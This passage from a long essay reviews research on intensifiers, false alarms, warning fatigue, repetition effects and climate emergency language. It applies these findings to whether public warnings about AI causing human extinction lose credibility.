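Intense language made messages clearer and more credible in some experiments and had no effect or the opposite effect in others, according to the review by Liebrecht and colleagues. One reason for the mixed results is that researchers have meant different things by "intense". Some changed the style, replacing "good" with "fantastic", while others changed the facts, replacing an injury with a death.

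According to language expectancy theory, whether strong wording works depends on how listeners expect the speaker to talk, and highly credible speakers can use a wider range of language without losing their audience. König and Jucks (2019), in *Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information*, tested this on 270 German students. Each read a forum post about brain scanning whose writer introduced himself as either a university scientist or an industry lobbyist. Some read a neutral version, and others read one in which he called the applications "breathtaking" and a result "simply groundbreaking".

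The enthusiastic version lowered the credibility of the information from 5.11 to 4.48 on a seven-point scale, and raised ratings of how manipulative the writer was from 2.70 to 3.85. It also lowered the scientist's ratings for integrity (4.79 to 4.28) and benevolence (4.50 to 3.93), while the lobbyist's hardly changed. The theory had suggested that enthusiasm would hurt the scientist less than the lobbyist. König and Jucks suggest that people expect scientists to be rational and objective, and expect lobbyists to promote their cause.

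If alarm works like enthusiasm, emotional language would damage an AI researcher's credibility more than a senator's. That assumption is quite uncertain, although König and Jucks report that aggressive language also reduced credibility in an earlier experiment of theirs. The post about brain scans was answering a calmly worded question, so strong feeling may have seemed out of place. A calm speaker could seem odd instead when the subject is human extinction.

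Hedging might not be safer either. Areni and Sparks explain in *Language power and persuasion* that studies of courtroom speech and advertising classify both intensifiers and hedges as "powerless" language, which signals low social status. But König and Jucks cite an experiment in which readers accepted a health article more readily when it used tentative wording such as "presumably". These results make it hard to advise AI researchers simply to replace strong words with cautious ones.

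Lawyers have worried about strong words losing their force for longer than AI researchers have. Guides to legal writing warn against "clearly" and "obviously", and one says that lawyers have used such words so much that they are beginning to suggest their opposite. Long and Christensen (2013), in *When Justices (Subconsciously) Attack*, summarise their own earlier study of appeals. More intensifiers in a brief usually went with more losses, particularly for the party appealing. But when the court's opinion was also full of intensifiers, appellants who used many of them won more often. Long and Christensen concluded that the words probably did not cause the losses, and that lawyers may use them when they expect to lose.

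Opinions of the US Supreme Court fit this idea, because judges who write dissents know they have lost. Long and Christensen counted how often 12 intensifiers, including "clearly", "very" and "absolutely", appeared in 526 opinions. Majority opinions used 0.82 intensifiers per 1,000 words and dissents used 1.19, about 45% more. All nine justices used more when dissenting. A reader who knows this has some reason to take "clearly" as a sign of a weak case.

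But a dissenter also has more freedom. Justice Antonin Scalia, whom they quote, enjoyed writing dissents because he did not have to accommodate his colleagues' views. Signers of the July 2026 staff letter on AI had similar freedom in their personal comments. Strong wording in those comments could mean that the signers felt they were losing the argument, or only that they did not have to agree on every word with a thousand others.

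### Could "extinction" go the way of "awfully"?

"Existential", "catastrophic" and "emergency" could plausibly bleach. People already speak of an existential threat to a company or a political party, where nobody expects any deaths. "Existential threat" also resembles "insanely jealous". Any threat to humanity's existence is very serious, so a listener who doesn't know the literal meaning can take "existential" to mean "very serious" without noticing a problem. Luo and colleagues studied intensifiers with similar origins, including "alarmingly" and "disastrously", but they classed "urgently" as an ordinary adverb and did not study adjectives or nouns.

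"Everyone dies" is a claim about what will happen, and repeating it does not weaken its meaning to "some people will be worse off". People do say they are dying of boredom, but the context usually makes the exaggeration obvious. The move from "loss of control" to "extinction" in 2023 also changed the stated danger, whereas Sanders's "national emergency" changed only the label. Research on intensifiers therefore applies more to his label than to the word "extinction". If people stop reacting to "everyone dies", they have probably stopped believing it or grown tired of hearing it.

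The timescales also differ. Prominent warnings about extinction from AI have been common for less than four years, while Luo and colleagues measured change decade by decade over 140 years. Bleaching is therefore unlikely so far, but not impossible, because everyday speech online may change faster than published fiction and their method could not detect a change since 2023.

Even complete bleaching need not make speakers seem dishonest. Nobody accuses a guest of lying for calling the host "awfully kind". Misunderstandings would arise earlier, while some people still take "existential threat" literally and others do not. A scientist who used the phrase to mean human extinction would then sound alarmist to some listeners, while others would think she meant an ordinary serious problem. She could avoid this by saying that everyone might die. Adding "literally" would not help much, since in 1990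 it was among the ten intensifiers in Luo and colleagues' data that were least similar in meaning to their source words.

To find out whether strong words in AI warnings are weakening, researchers would need to track both how the words are used and how listeners understand them. Luo and colleagues tracked word use but did not question listeners. Bennett and Goodman questioned listeners only once, about prices and other everyday qualities. Neither study dealt with AI. A study of AI warnings could collect dated statements from the same speakers and outlets each year and check whether "existential" and "catastrophic" increasingly describe milder harms. It would need comparison words of similar frequency, because a growing number of articles about AI would make almost any word appear in more contexts.

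The researchers could also ask a new sample of people every year how many deaths they think a speaker means by "existential threat" or "everyone dies", and how likely they think he considers that outcome. They would have to ask separately whether people believe him. If "existential threat" came to suggest fewer deaths while "everyone dies" did not, that would be good evidence of bleaching. If people understood both phrases as before but believed them less, that would be a loss of credibility rather than bleaching.

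## Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

Most research on the cry-wolf effect is about weather, because forecasters issue far more warnings than anyone does about AI and learn within hours which were false. Tornado warnings are an especially demanding test of public trust, since about three in four in the United States are false alarms, as Lim, Liu and Egnoto note in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). If a few false alarms were enough to destroy trust, people in areas where tornadoes are common would have stopped listening to the warnings long ago.

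### False alarms in the laboratory

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz published the founding experiments in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms*. He threatened people with painful shocks and then called the shocks off. Every false alarm made the warning system seem less trustworthy, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. But people who trust a warning less may still act on it, especially if acting is easy.

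*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) measured trust and action separately. In the study, 388 students played the manager of a company that keeps roads free of ice. On each of 60 nights, they saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting the roads cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving them unsalted cost $5,000 if it froze, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was 20% or more. Most students also got advice from a computer, and about half of those who did also saw the probability of freezing.

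Everyone faced the same nights, 18 of which brought frost. LeClerc and Joslyn varied the number of false alarms by changing how likely frost had to be before the aid advised salting. A higher threshold meant fewer false alarms but more frosts without a warning. In the table below, trust runs from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("completely"). A compliance score of 1.00 means students made the advised choice no more often than students who never saw the advice.

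| Aid advised salting from | False alarms | Frosts without a warning | Trust: advice only | Trust: advice and probability | Compliance: advice only | Compliance: advice and probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% chance of frost | 38 of 56 (68%) | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 (64%) | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 (60%) | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
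| 40% | 8 of 15 (53%) | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

With the 10% threshold, the aid advised salting almost every night, and students followed it less than with the 20% threshold. Students who saw only this advice could expect to lose $1,084 a night, the same as students who had no advice. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, LeClerc and Joslyn called this the first evidence from a controlled experiment of a significant cry-wolf effect in weather decisions, but said the effect was moderate.

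People who say they trust a forecaster do not necessarily follow its advice. The 40% threshold produced the fewest false alarms and, averaged over both groups, the highest trust. Yet students advised at that threshold made the advised choice no more often than students without advice, perhaps because the aid had failed to warn them of 11 frosts.

Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% removed 11 false alarms but did not significantly improve trust, compliance or decisions. This counts against Roulston and Smith's idea that forecasters could increase compliance by warning less often, at least when the change is small. Adding the probability to the advice helped more. At the 20% threshold, it raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the expected loss from $1,050 to $991 a night, though the evidence that it raised trust was weaker (p = 0.09). The experiment can't show how people treat an adviser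 who is usually right, because more than half of the advice to salt was false at every threshold.

*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) compared forecasts that differed much more in quality. Its 2,000 participants in the United Kingdom played ten "seasons" online. In each, they had 500 points, which they would lose if there was extreme weather, and they stated how much they would pay for protection. Every forecast gave a probability of extreme weather, with a warning if this was 60% or higher. In the first nine seasons, a third of the participants got accurate forecasts, and about a quarter of their warnings were false alarms. Another third got forecasts that often exaggerated the risk, and 58% of their warnings were false alarms. In the tenth season, everyone got an accurate forecast, but they weren't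 told it was accurate.

When that last forecast was a warning, people accustomed to accurate forecasts offered 330 points on average, and people accustomed to false alarms offered 305. This is a small cry-wolf effect (0.2 standard deviations). People accustomed to false alarms still offered far more after a warning than after a forecast without one (305 versus 170 points).

The players may even have been too trusting. The design of the game implies that extreme weather followed 72.5% of warnings from the accurate system and about 44% of those from the exaggerating one. A player who knew this and wanted only to maximise average winnings would have offered about 363 points with the accurate system and 218 with the exaggerating one, a difference of 145. The actual difference was 25. Nine seasons are too few to learn such rates exactly, and the probability attached to each warning may have kept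 people from dismissing it. Bolton and Katok's students were also more forgiving when they saw probabilities, so false alarms might do more harm to warnings given only in words.

Forecasts that often missed extreme weather made the remaining participants more cautious in general. They offered more than the accurate group both after a warning (349 points) and without one (202 points, compared with the accurate group's 170).

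Trust may also be slow to recover. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people trusted the better forecasts less if they had seen poor ones first. They rated their trust in the better forecasts at 2.36 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.86 for people who saw the better forecasts first.

### Tornadoes and hurricanes

Outside the laboratory, *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings that turn out false. In a regression that held constant other factors, such as the tornado's strength, a ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries.

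These effects are large, and death counts do not depend on survivors' memories. However, Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning. Areas with many false alarms might also have weaker houses or storms that are harder to forecast, and a regression can correct for such differences only if it includes them.

After studying the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri, the National Weather Service, which issues the warnings, concluded that frequent sirens had led many residents to become "desensitized or complacent", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Forecasters then tried harder to avoid false alarms. The national share of warnings that were false alarms fell from 73% in 2011 to 70% in 2015, but the share of tornadoes that forecasters detected fell from 75% to 58%. Some of the missed storms may have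 mattered little. Still, this looks like a poor trade-off, particularly as Simmons and Sutter estimated that trading detection against false alarms would not reduce casualties.

Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, surveyed people about tornado warnings. Those who believed that the Weather Service often gave false alarms or missed tornadoes trusted it less, and people with less trust were less inclined to respond to a future warning. This fits the cry-wolf story well, but people who already distrust the agency may also remember more of its mistakes. The responses were also hypothetical, and people do not always do what they say they would.

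Research on hurricanes gives much less reason to worry about false alarms. *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) examined how people responded to repeated evacuation orders, after two hurricanes in 1996. It found no clear evidence that an earlier false alarm kept people from evacuating. Residents seemed less bothered by false alarms than by official orders that took no account of their own situation. People also have days to follow a hurricane's path and judge the danger for themselves, which someone with minutes to reach a basement cannot do.

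Two later tornado studies asked people what they had done and reached conflicting results. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed 804 people by telephone within about a month of a tornado or tornado warning in their county. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have done anything in response. The estimates imply that a ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action, and about 39% lower odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing.

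Trainor and colleagues believed this was the first direct statistical evidence linking false alarms to protective behaviour, and urged "significant caution" in interpreting it. The simple correlations were weak. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part, and the sample overrepresented women, white people and people over 65.

Lim and colleagues surveyed about 4,000 people in 12 southeastern states in 2016 and found no such effect. Neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people had taken protective action. Their sample was larger, but they did not tie their interviews to a storm in the past month, so memory had more time to distort the answers. Their respondents also lived in counties with extremely high ratios, 87% on average. About 30% lived in counties where no tornado had followed any warning in five years. If most of the damage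 to trust happens before the ratio gets that high, a study of these counties could easily miss it.

These studies suggest that false alarms probably make people somewhat less responsive to later tornado warnings. The casualty records and the telephone interviews have different weaknesses, but both support this conclusion. The large estimate for deaths, however, is hard to reconcile with the small effect in the laboratory and with Lim and colleagues' finding of no effect. There is better evidence that a very high false-alarm ratio is dangerous than that reducing the ratio slightly would help.

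### Why people notice so few false alarms

People underestimate how often tornado warnings are false. Lim and colleagues' respondents put the figure at 39% on average, less than half the actual rate. People's beliefs about false alarms in their area had almost no correlation with their county's record. When Trainor and colleagues asked how frequent false alarms were on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time"), 65% answered 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings in most of these areas were false.

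One reason is that the Weather Service sends out warnings through sirens, phones and television but has no routine way to announce afterward that a warning was false, or why. A family that shelters from a violent thunderstorm may never learn whether a tornado touched down ten miles away.

People also disagree with the Weather Service, and with each other, about what a false alarm is. The agency counts any tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado is observed in the area and period it covered. About 41% of Trainor and colleagues' respondents described a false alarm as a reasonable warning of something that then did not happen. Another 35% described it as a warning given without good reason, through an honest error or, in some answers, a lie. A few said that no tornado warning was a false alarm. A warning that people think someone invented damages their trust in a forecaster's competence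 and sincerity far more than a warning about a storm that weakens at the last moment.

People who trusted their local forecasters more also thought false alarms were rarer. False alarms may reduce trust, but trust may also make people less likely to count a warning as a false alarm.

It is puzzling that the false-alarm ratio would affect people's behaviour if they don't know what it is. They might learn from experience to distrust warnings without being able to put a number on it. Or something else about the counties could explain both the false alarms and the weaker response. Trainor and colleagues acknowledge that "parts of the causal puzzle" are missing.

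Surprisingly, Lim and colleagues found that people who believed a larger share of tornado warnings were false alarms were slightly more likely to have acted on a warning. Each extra percentage point was associated with about 0.8% higher odds of acting. Perhaps people who take shelter are more likely to notice when no tornado comes.

About 44% of respondents said a false alarm would make them more critical of future warnings, and 55% said they would look for more information before deciding what to do, but 58% said they would be more likely to listen and follow directions. Respondents reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. This would make sense if people treat a false alarm as a lucky escape.

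### The dam sirens of Carnation

Carnation, Washington, a town of just over 2,000 people, is downstream of a 200-foot dam owned by the city of Seattle. If the dam failed, a 30-foot wave could flood the town. Seattle tests the warning sirens every Wednesday at noon, and residents learn as children that a siren at any other time means they must leave for higher ground.

In July 2020, a crew working on a dam's warning system set it off by accident. The sirens sounded for more than 40 minutes, and a loudspeaker announced that the dam had failed. According to Nautilus, traffic jammed the roads. Collienne Becker, a resident, got stuck, drove home and waited in her driveway to die. A man in a passing car told her that it was a false alarm.

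This was the first of eight false alarms in four years. After the sixth, in August 2023, the town declared a state of emergency to get Seattle to fix the system. Each time the alarm sounded, the mayor, Jim Ribail, drove to the evacuation site and waited for the residents, but "nobody's coming up", he found. Becker told Nautilus that if the siren sounded again she would probably panic but would first try to find out whether it was real. She said "I just don't trust it anymore", though she knew that waiting was probably the wrong decision.

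The mayor's account describes a far bigger change than any of the experiments found, though it is not a measurement, and some people may have gone elsewhere or quickly learned from their phones that nothing was wrong. These alarms were malfunctions rather than forecasts, so residents had no reason to think they had narrowly escaped a real danger. The dam had also never failed, so no accurate warning had ever offset the false ones.

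The director of Carnation's senior center, however, said that the false alarms had left her organisation better prepared to evacuate. A false alarm can also frighten people for years and still make them slower to respond to the next one. Becker, despite her distrust, started leaving town every Wednesday because she could not bear to hear the test.

### How much of this applies to AI?

None of the experiments or field studies of false alarms tested anything like a warning that AI could cause human extinction. A tornado warning comes from one official agency, concerns the next hour or so and tells people to take shelter. A warning about extinction from AI may come from a senator, a former employee or a computer scientist, and experts may contradict it the same day. It often gives people nothing definite to do, and no one may know for decades whether it is true.

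In the weather studies, the agency that gave the false alarm would also give the next warning, but the next warning about AI may come from someone else. An earlier false alarm should count against the new speaker only to the extent that both speakers relied on the same reasoning, though many listeners will not distinguish between them.

Rival voices also change how people learn about failed warnings. The Weather Service does not publicise its false alarms, and people underestimate their number. Warnings about AI have critics who have strong reasons to publicise failed predictions, so the public could easily overestimate how many there have been, and may already do so. The open call for failed predictions of catastrophe turned up none, so if Kevin Roose was right that people were discounting the warnings, credibility can suffer from false alarms that never happened.

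The long wait also limits what we can learn from the experiments about AI warnings. Players in the salting game saw each result at once, so their reactions apply mostly to warnings with a deadline and to smaller predictions about what AI will soon do. For the rest, people have to judge the speaker by other signs, and the weather studies provide little evidence of how they do that.

The relief that Lim and colleagues found may not carry over to AI warnings either. When a tornado warning expires, people know that they are safe and have usually lost no more than part of an evening. With AI, there is no moment when people know that the danger has passed. If governments stopped the development of superintelligence for five years and nothing terrible happened, people would disagree about whether the precaution had been needed, as they did with the Year 2000 bug. Officials and companies that had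 paid for the pause would be in much the same position as the students who spent $1,000 on salt for a night without frost. They might well be less willing to pay again. Ordinary listeners who had paid nothing would have less reason for resentment.

Researchers would also find it hard to decide what counts as ignoring a warning about AI. After a weather warning they can ask whether people took shelter, but for AI they would probably have to measure trust, worry or support for a law. In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, the advice with the highest average trust had no effect on what people did, so falling trust in AI experts would be poor evidence that people had become less willing to restrict AI.

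Carnation is the closest of these cases to AI in one respect, because its residents feared a disaster that had never happened. Lim told Nautilus that people used to tornadoes may not be a good guide to how people respond to an unprecedented dam failure. Carnation reminded him of January 2018, when phones across Hawaii showed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile and a second message withdrew it 38 minutes later. Many people looked to their neighbours or the internet before deciding what to do, and some took the lack of air raid sirens as a sign the threat might not be real. Afterward, at least one person told researchers he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be better prepared next time.

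People who hear that AI could kill everyone may likewise look at what others are doing. They can see that Coxon quit his job, and that Hubinger agreed with him but stayed. Someone who thinks that people who really feared extinction would all quit may take Hubinger's staying as a sign that the danger is exaggerated, regardless of how accurate past warnings were.

The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies that openness can reduce scepticism and increase trust in the message and its source. People who warn about AI could be open about which of their predictions failed and why. But no agency speaks for all of them, and one person's openness may do little for the credibility of the others.

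False reassurance, by contrast, could make people more cautious. In Hembach-Stunden and colleagues' experiment, people who had suffered losses without a warning paid more for protection even when the forecast was good. If an AI system caused serious harm after prominent experts had called fears of such harm absurd, the public might become more cautious than any warning had made it.

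## Does hearing the same warning too often wear people out?

People can stop responding to a repeated warning even if it has never been wrong, although repetition, unlike a false alarm, gives them no reason to doubt it. Hospital staff call this alarm fatigue when it happens with bedside monitors. But many monitor alarms are false or need no action, so it is hard to tell whether staff are weary of them or justifiably doubt them. Weariness and doubt are easier to separate with computer security warnings.

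### Warnings on a screen

Schneier (2015), in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, quotes the abstract of a brain-imaging study that found "a dramatic drop" in visual processing after people had seen a warning only twice, and further decreases with more viewings. According to one theory of habituation, the brain compares each new sight with its memory of earlier ones and responds less if they match.

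Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned the brains and tracked the eyes of 15 people while showing them security warnings on five consecutive days. The number of times people's eyes came to rest on a warning fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered overnight. It fell more slowly for warnings that changed their appearance, for example by turning red or wobbling.

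The same researchers then tested whether people heed warnings less as they see more of them. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked phone apps from an online store, seeing about five permission warnings each weekday. About a third of these warnings listed something the researchers had told the students never to accept, such as letting the app sell their browsing data. At first the students rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, the rate had fallen to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same and 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

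The apps were safe, so students who ignored a warning saw nothing bad happen. Part of the decline could therefore come from experience, much like a cry-wolf effect. But the apps were equally harmless for both groups, so this can't easily explain the 21-percentage-point gap between them. When the researchers asked the students afterward how much the risky permissions concerned them, the average answer was 6.03 out of 7, so people can pay less attention to warnings about something they still believe is dangerous.

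Making a warning more alarming may not stop people from ignoring it. Vance and colleagues describe an earlier laboratory study of online banking in which the warnings became increasingly alarming, and most people still ignored them. In another study, people saw a rapid series of identical messages, and only 14% immediately noticed when the content changed. Someone who skips every article about AI and extinction could likewise miss the one that contains new evidence.

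Warnings about AI already vary more than dialogue boxes do, because they come from different people after different events. Readers can also learn something from these differences, as they could from Hubinger's support for Coxon, but not from a red background.

### Tired of hearing about it

People can also grow sick of a message they have read. Researchers call this message fatigue, which is weariness and avoidance caused by too many messages on one subject. Many of them measure it with a questionnaire that So, Kim and Cohen published in 2017. *The Role of Fear, Hope, Message Fatigue, and Message Shocking Value*, an experiment on COVID-19 messages, used eight items adapted from that questionnaire, including "Messages about COVID-19 are all beginning to sound the same to me".

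*Investigating Oral Health Information Avoidance Among Chinese Young Adults* cites earlier evidence that people who are more fatigued by health information avoid it more. Fatigue can also make people resist what a message asks of them, according to *Sepsis brought him to his knees*, a Canadian study of how to teach the public about sepsis. Dense and overly elaborate messages tend to worsen fatigue. However, a link between fatigue and avoidance does not show which came first, since someone who never cared about a subject will probably find even a few messages about it tiresome.

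During the pandemic, many people were tired of the messages but still willing to take precautions. In *The Relationship between Future Anxiety Due to COVID-19 and Vigilance*, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I am sick of hearing about problems associated with COVID-19". The average was 4.20 on a seven-point scale, just above the neutral midpoint. The same people averaged 5.30 on willingness to keep wearing masks, keep their distance and give up convenience. These averages do not show whether the most tired people were also the least willing.

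The Pandemic Fatigue Scale, which *Pandemic Fatigue and Anxiety Sensitivity as Associated Factors With Posttraumatic Stress Symptoms* used with South Korean students, distinguishes being tired of information from being tired of protective behaviour. Most people have taken no precautions against AI that they could tire of. They could be tired of hearing about extinction and still vote for a candidate who promised to regulate AI, since voting would take little effort and would not require them to read more about the risk.

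### What Australians meant by "warning fatigue"

Bushfires are in some ways a better comparison for AI than tornadoes. Australian authorities warn about them every summer, but a major disaster comes only once every ten or twenty years. *Warning Fatigue* (Mackie, 2013), a doctoral thesis, analysed interviews with 36 people in fire-prone areas, many of whom brought up the subject themselves. One spoke of "terror-fatigue". Another, who had been told every year to expect a bad season, said "I never took any notice".

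Yet Mackie found that the residents she interviewed in Victoria were deeply interested in the risk of fire, and all of them had a plan for what to do. They were tired of official warnings partly because they trusted them less than their own knowledge of the wind, the vegetation and the local roads. Some also disliked the new top category, "Catastrophic" or "Code Red", which the authorities introduced after the deadly Black Saturday fires of 2009. They associated it with a once-in-a-generation disaster and thought using it several times a summer would make people complacent.

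Mackie suspected that warning fatigue had several components, so she asked 33 residents questions about ten possible ones. Answers about five of them were related closely enough to combine into a single measure: distrust of the source, a sense of being warned too much, false alarms, scepticism and helplessness. Worry did not fit with these five, so being tired of warnings was not simply the opposite of being worried about fire. These results are tentative because the sample was so small.

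We also can't tell from this measure whether repetition alone tires people, because it counts false alarms and distrust as part of fatigue. People who felt they were warned too often also tended to complain of false alarms (a correlation of 0.76). A resident who says she is tired of warnings may mean that there are too many, that they are usually wrong, or that she can do nothing about a large fire. Fewer warnings might help with the first complaint but not the last.

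The 33 residents answered the questions once a month through the fire season of 2011–12. Their fatigue fell slightly, from 65.7 to 61.0 on a scale from 18 to 126, although Mackie had expected it to rise as the warnings accumulated. The season was extraordinarily wet, with more danger from floods than from fire, so people received few bushfire warnings. Mackie also suggests that talk in the media over the winter had worn people out before the official warnings began, which would mean that an agency could suffer from fatigue it did not cause.

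*Warning fatigue is not a myth*, a summary by Bushfire CRC, the research centre that funded the thesis, says that fatigue reduced people's attention to warnings and affected their response. This claim is stronger than the evidence, which consists of what people said about themselves and, in some cases, what they thought others would do. Mackie noticed that several residents predicted other people would stop listening, while implying that they themselves would not.

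### When repetition makes a claim more believable

Repetition can also make people believe a message more. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for small studies with weak results that seemed to have gone unpublished, they estimated that repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, a small effect.

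Repeating a statement can make it seem truer. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested 567 people and found this effect immediately and after a day, a week and a month.

Repeating a claim can make it seem truer, though most of the gain comes early. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) had 57 people read obscure facts, such as how long giraffes are pregnant, up to 27 times. A week later, the participants rated how true these and some new facts seemed, on a scale from 1 to 6. New facts averaged 3.64, facts seen once 4.26, and facts seen nine times 4.78. Facts seen 27 times averaged 4.87, which was not significantly higher than after nine viewings, but the extra repetition had not made them less believable.

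Hassan and Barber point out that habituation could partly explain why repeated claims feel true. Neurons respond less to something familiar, and some researchers think this is because the brain is processing it more easily. The weaker response that looks like a problem in a security warning might therefore make a repeated claim more convincing. Each time people hear that AI might cause human extinction, they could pay less attention to the statement and still find it more believable.

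However, the effect depends heavily on the circumstances. The table gives some of the averages that Ye and colleagues found, in standard deviations.

| Type of study | Effect of repetition on truth ratings |
| --- | --- |
| Trivia and other standard statements | 0.41 |
| News headlines | 0.17 |
| People judged whether the statement was true when they first saw it | 0.10 |
| A cue indicated at first exposure that the statement was false | −0.18 |

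All of these limits matter for AI warnings. People often see these warnings in headlines, and a claim about human extinction is startling enough that many will immediately ask whether it is true. The article may also quote an expert who says it isn't, which could work like a cue that the claim is false. Repetition also doesn't reliably make statements more believable when people find them extremely implausible, as some surely find AI extinction.

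Repeating a warning may also make people suspect that someone is trying to persuade them. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which participants read an interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The claim that microcredit had reduced poverty appeared up to seven times. Repetition by itself seemed to make the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect an attempt to persuade them and trust the speaker less, which reduced their belief. Similarly, in a meta-analysis of advertising that Hassan and Barber cite, attitudes improved over about the first ten exposures to an advertisement and then got worse. Readers are more likely to become suspicious of an activist who makes the same point in every interview than of a claim they pick up from unrelated articles.

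Repetition can also make reassuring claims more believable. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports this effect among people who accept climate science. If "AI doom is science fiction" appears as often as "AI could kill everyone", familiarity may make both sound truer. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found that repetition did not increase belief in advertising claims when people focused on whether the claims were accurate.

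### Does one worry push out another?

People might also lose interest in a danger because something else frightens them more. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people can only worry so much, so a new fear reduces the old ones. Researchers found signs of this after the 2008 recession, when concern about climate change declined. The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a much more severe test of the hypothesis.

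*Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020, three months into lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was as serious as before. On the fourth, the average rating of how serious it was for themselves and their families fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People were no more likely than before to say that the media was too alarmist about issues like climate change. In the second survey, 55% called climate change the bigger threat to the future of the world, and 33% chose COVID-19.

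Attention to climate change did fall during the pandemic, however. The share of British tweets that included the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) also found that as people in the United States, Italy and China worried more about COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it.

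Surveys may make worry about climate change look more stable than it is in daily life. CU Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) describes experiments in which directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even for a moment, made it seem more frightening. A survey question about climate change also directs attention to it, so people who had not thought about the subject for months might report as much worry as ever. A 2025 review, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, calls the evidence for the hypothesis mixed.

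Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of people's pool of worry, since attitudes become more stable as people grow familiar with a subject. If that is right, worry about AI could be easier to displace, because most people have known about it for only a few years. Stable attitudes are also harder for campaigners to shift. Whether people had heard about climate strikes, wildfires or melting glaciers was not significantly correlated with a change in how serious they thought the problem was.

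### Who hears about AI often enough to get tired of it?

People are most likely to tire of a warning when they encounter it often and always in the same form. The app-store experiment is good evidence for this. The evidence that people tire faster when they can do nothing about a danger is weaker, and comes mostly from what Australian residents said and from Mackie's small survey. The students in the app-store experiment could easily respond to the warning by choosing another app, but many stopped doing so anyway.

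Repetition is more likely to help when people have heard a claim only a few times, find it plausible, do not feel pressured to accept it and are not thinking hard about whether it is true.

Someone who follows the news casually probably hears every few weeks that AI could cause extinction, except during a surge like that of September 2026. That is far less often than five warnings a day. The warnings also come from different people, and attention has time to recover between them. Hearing the claim a second or third time may still make such a person believe it more, though probably not much more, because repetition has only a small effect on belief in headlines.

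AI researchers, journalists who cover the industry and people who argue about it online may meet the same arguments every day, and they are used to asking whether a claim is true, so they get more of the fatigue and less of the benefit of repetition than the public does. They also write much of the commentary about whether the public has grown tired of the warnings. Like the residents who expected their neighbours to stop listening, they could easily be wrong.

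Casual readers and insiders differ less in what they can do. People who warn about AI rarely ask ordinary readers for more than a signature or support for a law, and readers may doubt that either would prevent extinction. One of the Australians complained that articles after the Black Saturday fires left people feeling helpless and included too little about "what you should do next time". People who warn about AI could make readers feel less helpless by naming a particular bill or decision and explaining how it would reduce the danger.

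## What did emergency language and deadlines do for climate change?

Campaigners and journalists have used emergency language about climate change far more widely than anyone has yet used it about AI. In 2019 The Guardian announced that it would use stronger terms such as "climate emergency" and "climate crisis" in place of "climate change". According to a count that Grist cites, "climate crisis" was 20 times as common in 2021 as in 2018, and "climate emergency" was 76 times as common. By 2021, about 2,000 cities, town councils and countries had declared an emergency. Deadlines also spread, especially the claim that the world had 12 years left. If emergency language and deadlines quickly ruined the credibility of the people who used them, research on climate change should show it.

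### A stronger name for the same problem

In *Upping the ante?*, Feldman and Hart (2021) showed made-up tweets attributed to the Associated Press to more than 2,300 people. Some tweets were about threats such as wildfires, some about responses such as states' climate plans, and others about both. Different people saw the same news with the term "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency". The choice of term made no difference to their fear, their hope, their belief that people could solve the problem together, their support for climate policy or their intention to take political action.

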